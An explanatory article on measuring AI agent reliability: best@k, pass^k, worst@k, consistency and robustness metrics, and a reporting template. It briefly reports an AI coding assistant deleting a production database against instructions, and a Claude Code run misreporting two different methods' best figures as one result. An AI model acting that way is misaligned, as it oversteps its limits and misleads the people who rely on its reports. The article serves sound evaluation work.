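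So the gap between the mean and best@3 here mostly measures protection against failed runs. Three attempts made it more likely that one would work, but the agent tried few new ideas across them. Another agent with the same mean and best@3 could have tried three different methods, one of which turned out to be good. The scores don't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the runs.

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and the absolute scores are out of date. The same researchers also tested two commercial coding agents. Claude Code, with Opus 4.5, scored 0.985 in continual learning but produced no valid result on three of the five tasks. Codex, with GPT-5.2, averaged 0.62.

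### Training for the best attempt

Training can raise best@k while lowering the mean. Walder and Karkhanis trained a version of Gemma 2, a Google language model, to maximize pass@8. Its pass@16 rose from 42.59% to 48.37%, while its pass@1 fell from 22.24% to 20.69%. The trained model is better for someone who makes 16 attempts and can recognize a correct answer, but slightly worse for someone who makes only one.

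Training can raise pass@8 while lowering the average success rate, because pass@8 changes little when a model becomes more reliable at a task it already solves fairly often. Suppose a model never solves task 1 and solves task 2 in 90% of attempts, and training changes those rates to 10% and 60%.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 90% | 45% | 50% |
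| After training | 10% | 60% | 35% | 78% |

Pass@8 on task 1 rises from 0 to 57%. On task 2 it stays above 99.9%, because eight attempts almost always include a success at either of that task's success rates. Best@k behaves the same way with graded scores.

Training can also make an agent more reliable while barely changing pass@k. In Milletarì and Kundu's experiment with Qwen-3.8-27B, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@20 but raised the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20, the chances that all 5 or all 20 attempts pass. A developer who looked only at pass@20 would have missed this improvement.

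### Passing every time

Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the usual measure of repeated success. If an agent passes a task with probability p, it passes k times in a row with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.9, that probability is 43% for eight attempts and 12% for 20.

A benchmark's average pass^k depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks, so it can't be calculated from the mean pass rate alone. Suppose two agents both have a mean pass rate of 60%. If the first always passes the same 60% of the tasks and never passes the others, its average pass^20 is 60%. If the second has a 60% chance of passing any task on each attempt, its average pass^20 is about 0.004%.

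Real models differ in this way too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business-software tasks, such as changing a booking or handling an insurance claim. These are the results for five of them, as shares of the 507 tasks:

| Model | Mean pass rate | Passed at least once | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
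| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same mean, but Astra passed more than three times as many tasks in all 20 runs. Astra got the same verdict every time on 378 tasks (231 passes and 147 failures), compared with only 99 for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5 has the highest mean and the highest share of tasks passed every time, but it ranks ninth of the 18 models on tasks passed at least once.

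The last column counts tasks directly. The paper's pass^20 for Kimi-K3 is higher, at 17.60%, because it raises each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 passes in 20 runs contributes 0.36, even though the agent failed it once. This formula overestimates pass^20 on average, but it keeps some information that a strict count discards about tasks the agent nearly always passes.

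Even 20 passes in 20 runs of a task are limited evidence of reliability. An agent with a true pass rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of passing all 20, so a failure rate as high as one in seven is hard to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails a task less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure.

### Low scores and a stated standard

With graded scores, worst@k measures the lowest score among k attempts. It can be computed from the same runs as best@k, so it is easy to report both for the same k.

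A low quantile is similar to worst@k, the lowest score in k attempts, but doesn't require choosing k. For example, the 10th percentile is the score that 90% of attempts reach or exceed. On average, the lowest of k attempts falls 1/(k + 1) of the way up the distribution, so worst@9 is a rough substitute for the 10th percentile.

Estimating a low quantile takes many attempts. With eight attempts, there is a 43% chance that all of them score above the agent's 10th percentile. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one score at or below it. Pooling attempts from many tasks gives more data, but the lowest scores in the pool may then come mainly from hard tasks instead of unlucky runs.

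The share of attempts that reach a stated threshold is often the most useful figure for a reader. The threshold needs a practical meaning, such as the accuracy of the method already in use, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing the scores. ResearchGym's 1 in 15 is a figure of this kind.

None of these figures distinguishes between failures that have the same score. If the lowest possible score is 0, an empty file and a deleted database could both score 0, even though deleting a database does much more harm.

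### Reliability beyond repeated success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a broader definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four parts and measures them with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

**Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money. For outcomes, the score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the pass rate. The score is 0 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.64 at 90%, and 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, so it means little without the pass rate.

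**Robustness** compares an agent's accuracy under normal conditions with its accuracy after the evaluator makes a tool time out, reorders the fields in a database response or rewords the instructions. The score is the second accuracy divided by the first, capped at 1.

**Predictability** measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main metric is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent is 90% confident and fails, that run scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

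**Safety** here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99. In one incident they cite, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

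They applied the metrics to 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same group, reports moderate gains in highly structured settings and barely any on open-ended tasks. Most models handled technical faults well, but some were sensitive to how a user phrased a request. Overall, the models' stated confidence moved closer to their actual success rates, but they did not become reliably better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

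Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. If some of those ways work very well, the same variety will raise best@k.

These metrics need some adaptation for tasks with graded results. The outcome formula assumes that each attempt passes or fails, so an evaluator can instead report the spread of scores, and can compute the robustness ratio from mean scores. Taking similar steps each time matters when someone has to audit the process, but Rabanser and colleagues note that it may be undesirable in open-ended creative work. There is little point in making eight aircraft designs, for example, if they all come from the same steps.

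Predictability is also easy to measure on open-ended tasks. Cole and colleagues asked each model to predict a range with an 80% chance of containing its hidden score. The range contained the score in only 55% of runs, and the score fell below the range in 44%. A user who relied on those ranges would have been disappointed far more often than the 20% implied by the stated confidence.

### What repeated runs of a fixed task leave out

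Repeating a task shows how much the result varies when the task stays the same. But in practice, the next customer will phrase the request differently, have different records or want something else. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. This limitation applies to pass^k and worst@k as well as best@k.

Results from one kind of work may not carry over to another, even when the tasks look alike. In the business-software tests, Kimi-K3 passed 82% of its attempts at retail tasks but 41% at internal IT support for a bank. Twenty more runs of the retail tasks would have made the 82% figure more precise, but they couldn't have shown that the pass rate for IT support was so much lower.

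The tests also miss some kinds of failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a language model to play the customer, whose wording varies between runs. But the customer always cooperates, keeps the same goal and isn't meant to misremember facts. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the grader checks only the final records, so an agent that makes the right change and then tells the customer something false can still pass.

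Repeated runs can agree and all be wrong for the same reason. If an agent always tunes its program to the practice cases, its eight attempts may have similar scores on those cases and all fail on new ones. The small spread in scores would then look like reliability. Testing the programs on new cases would reveal the problem, but running more attempts on the practice cases would not.

Agents also change over time, because companies update models and the software around them. Princeton University therefore recommends repeating evaluations at regular intervals. It also recommends rewording requests and deliberately introducing faults. An evaluator with a budget for 20 runs of a task could use ten on the original version and ten on these variants. The evaluator should report the two sets separately, since a combined best@k would not describe any particular task.

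### When retries make the best result attainable

For a task such as speeding up a program, there is a good argument that the erratic agent's failures don't matter. If it succeeds half the time, a user can run it until it succeeds.

Taking the best of k attempts works only if someone can recognize the best result, failed attempts do no lasting harm, and the user can afford all k attempts. The agent must also have a realistic chance of succeeding at the task.

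The business-software tests show what happens when the first two conditions fail. Of nearly 80,000 failed runs across 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent had changed something in the records. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error, so a user would have had little reason to retry. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent left a change that the task didn't call for, so a second attempt on a live system would start from damaged records.

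Retries also do little for tasks that an agent consistently fails. With a perfect check and 20 attempts, GPT-6 Astra would go from passing 58% of the tasks on average to 71%, and Kimi-K3 from 57% to 94%. A company that had such a check and could safely undo failed attempts might reasonably choose Kimi-K3. Otherwise, Astra would probably be the better choice because its results are more consistent.

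The best of several runs may not be good enough, even when a user can identify it. Agents in ResearchGym could run the official scoring script, so a user could have picked the best of three runs without any hidden information. On four of the five tasks, that run was still worse than the supplied method.

Imperfect selection reduces the benefit of retries further, and so does the time they take away from longer runs, as the OWE-Bench experiments showed.

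When all the conditions hold, best@k is the average result of a larger procedure that makes k attempts and returns the best one. That procedure has its own reliability. With four attempts and a perfect check, the erratic agent returns a score of 1 for about 94% of jobs and 0 for the rest, so the chance that four jobs in a row all succeed is about 77%. Someone who sells the procedure as a product should test it as a single agent by running it several times on each task and reporting its mean score, its worst results and the share of results that meet the standard.

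### A reporting template

The table shows an example report for the five scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. It assumes users would make three attempts and need a score of at least 0.50. The selector is the set of visible tests from the earlier example. The costs and time limit are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts run (n) | 5, each from a clean copy; none excluded or repeated |
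| Attempts assumed (k) | 3, chosen before the first run |
| Stated time limit | 4 hours; average used 2 hours |
| Mean score | 0.42 |
| Spread | Standard deviation 0.33; range 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Best@k for k = 1 to 5 | 0.42, 0.62, **0.75**, 0.84, 0.90 |
| Worst@k for k = 1 to 5 | 0.42, 0.22, **0.15**, 0.12, 0.10 |
| Attempts scoring at least 0.50 | 2 of 5 (40%; 95% interval 12% to 77%) |
| Selected score for k = 3 | 0.66, chosen by visible tests; 73% of the possible gain |
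| Cost | $6 per attempt; $18 for three |
| Grading rule | A program scores hidden cases; 0 is the starting solution and 1 the estimated ceiling; invalid work scores 0 |
| Inspection | Someone read the full record of every attempt and found no exploits |

A single attempt scores 0.42 on average, and two of the five attempts (40%) were good enough to use. Someone who runs three attempts and picks one using the visible tests can expect a score of about 0.66, while always picking the best of the three would give 0.75. The interval around the 40% is wide because five attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often this agent meets the standard.

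For a whole benchmark, the spread should be the typical standard deviation between attempts at the same task, because the standard deviation of all scores together would mostly reflect how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Main results also need margins of error, with a statement of whether these apply to the benchmark's own tasks or to similar tasks in general. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting the mean, success under retries and repeated success together, with enough detail on individual tasks to show any that got worse.

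All figures for an attempt must describe the same piece of work. In one ResearchGym run on matching images with captions, Claude Code built two versions of its method. One scored 79.0% at finding captions for images and 0.1% at finding images for captions. The other scored 0.1% at finding captions and 79.26% at finding images. The agent reported the two high figures as one method's results, and the researchers rejected them.

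Publishing every attempt's score, cost and running time lets readers recalculate the results for another k or another standard. The order of the figures should depend on how people will use the agent. Princeton University argues that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews, but that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for an agent that handles customers or databases alone. For the coding assistant, the selected score and best@k can come first if the mean is next to them. For the unsupervised agent, the share of attempts that meet the standard and the worst results should come first, and best@k can go in an appendix.
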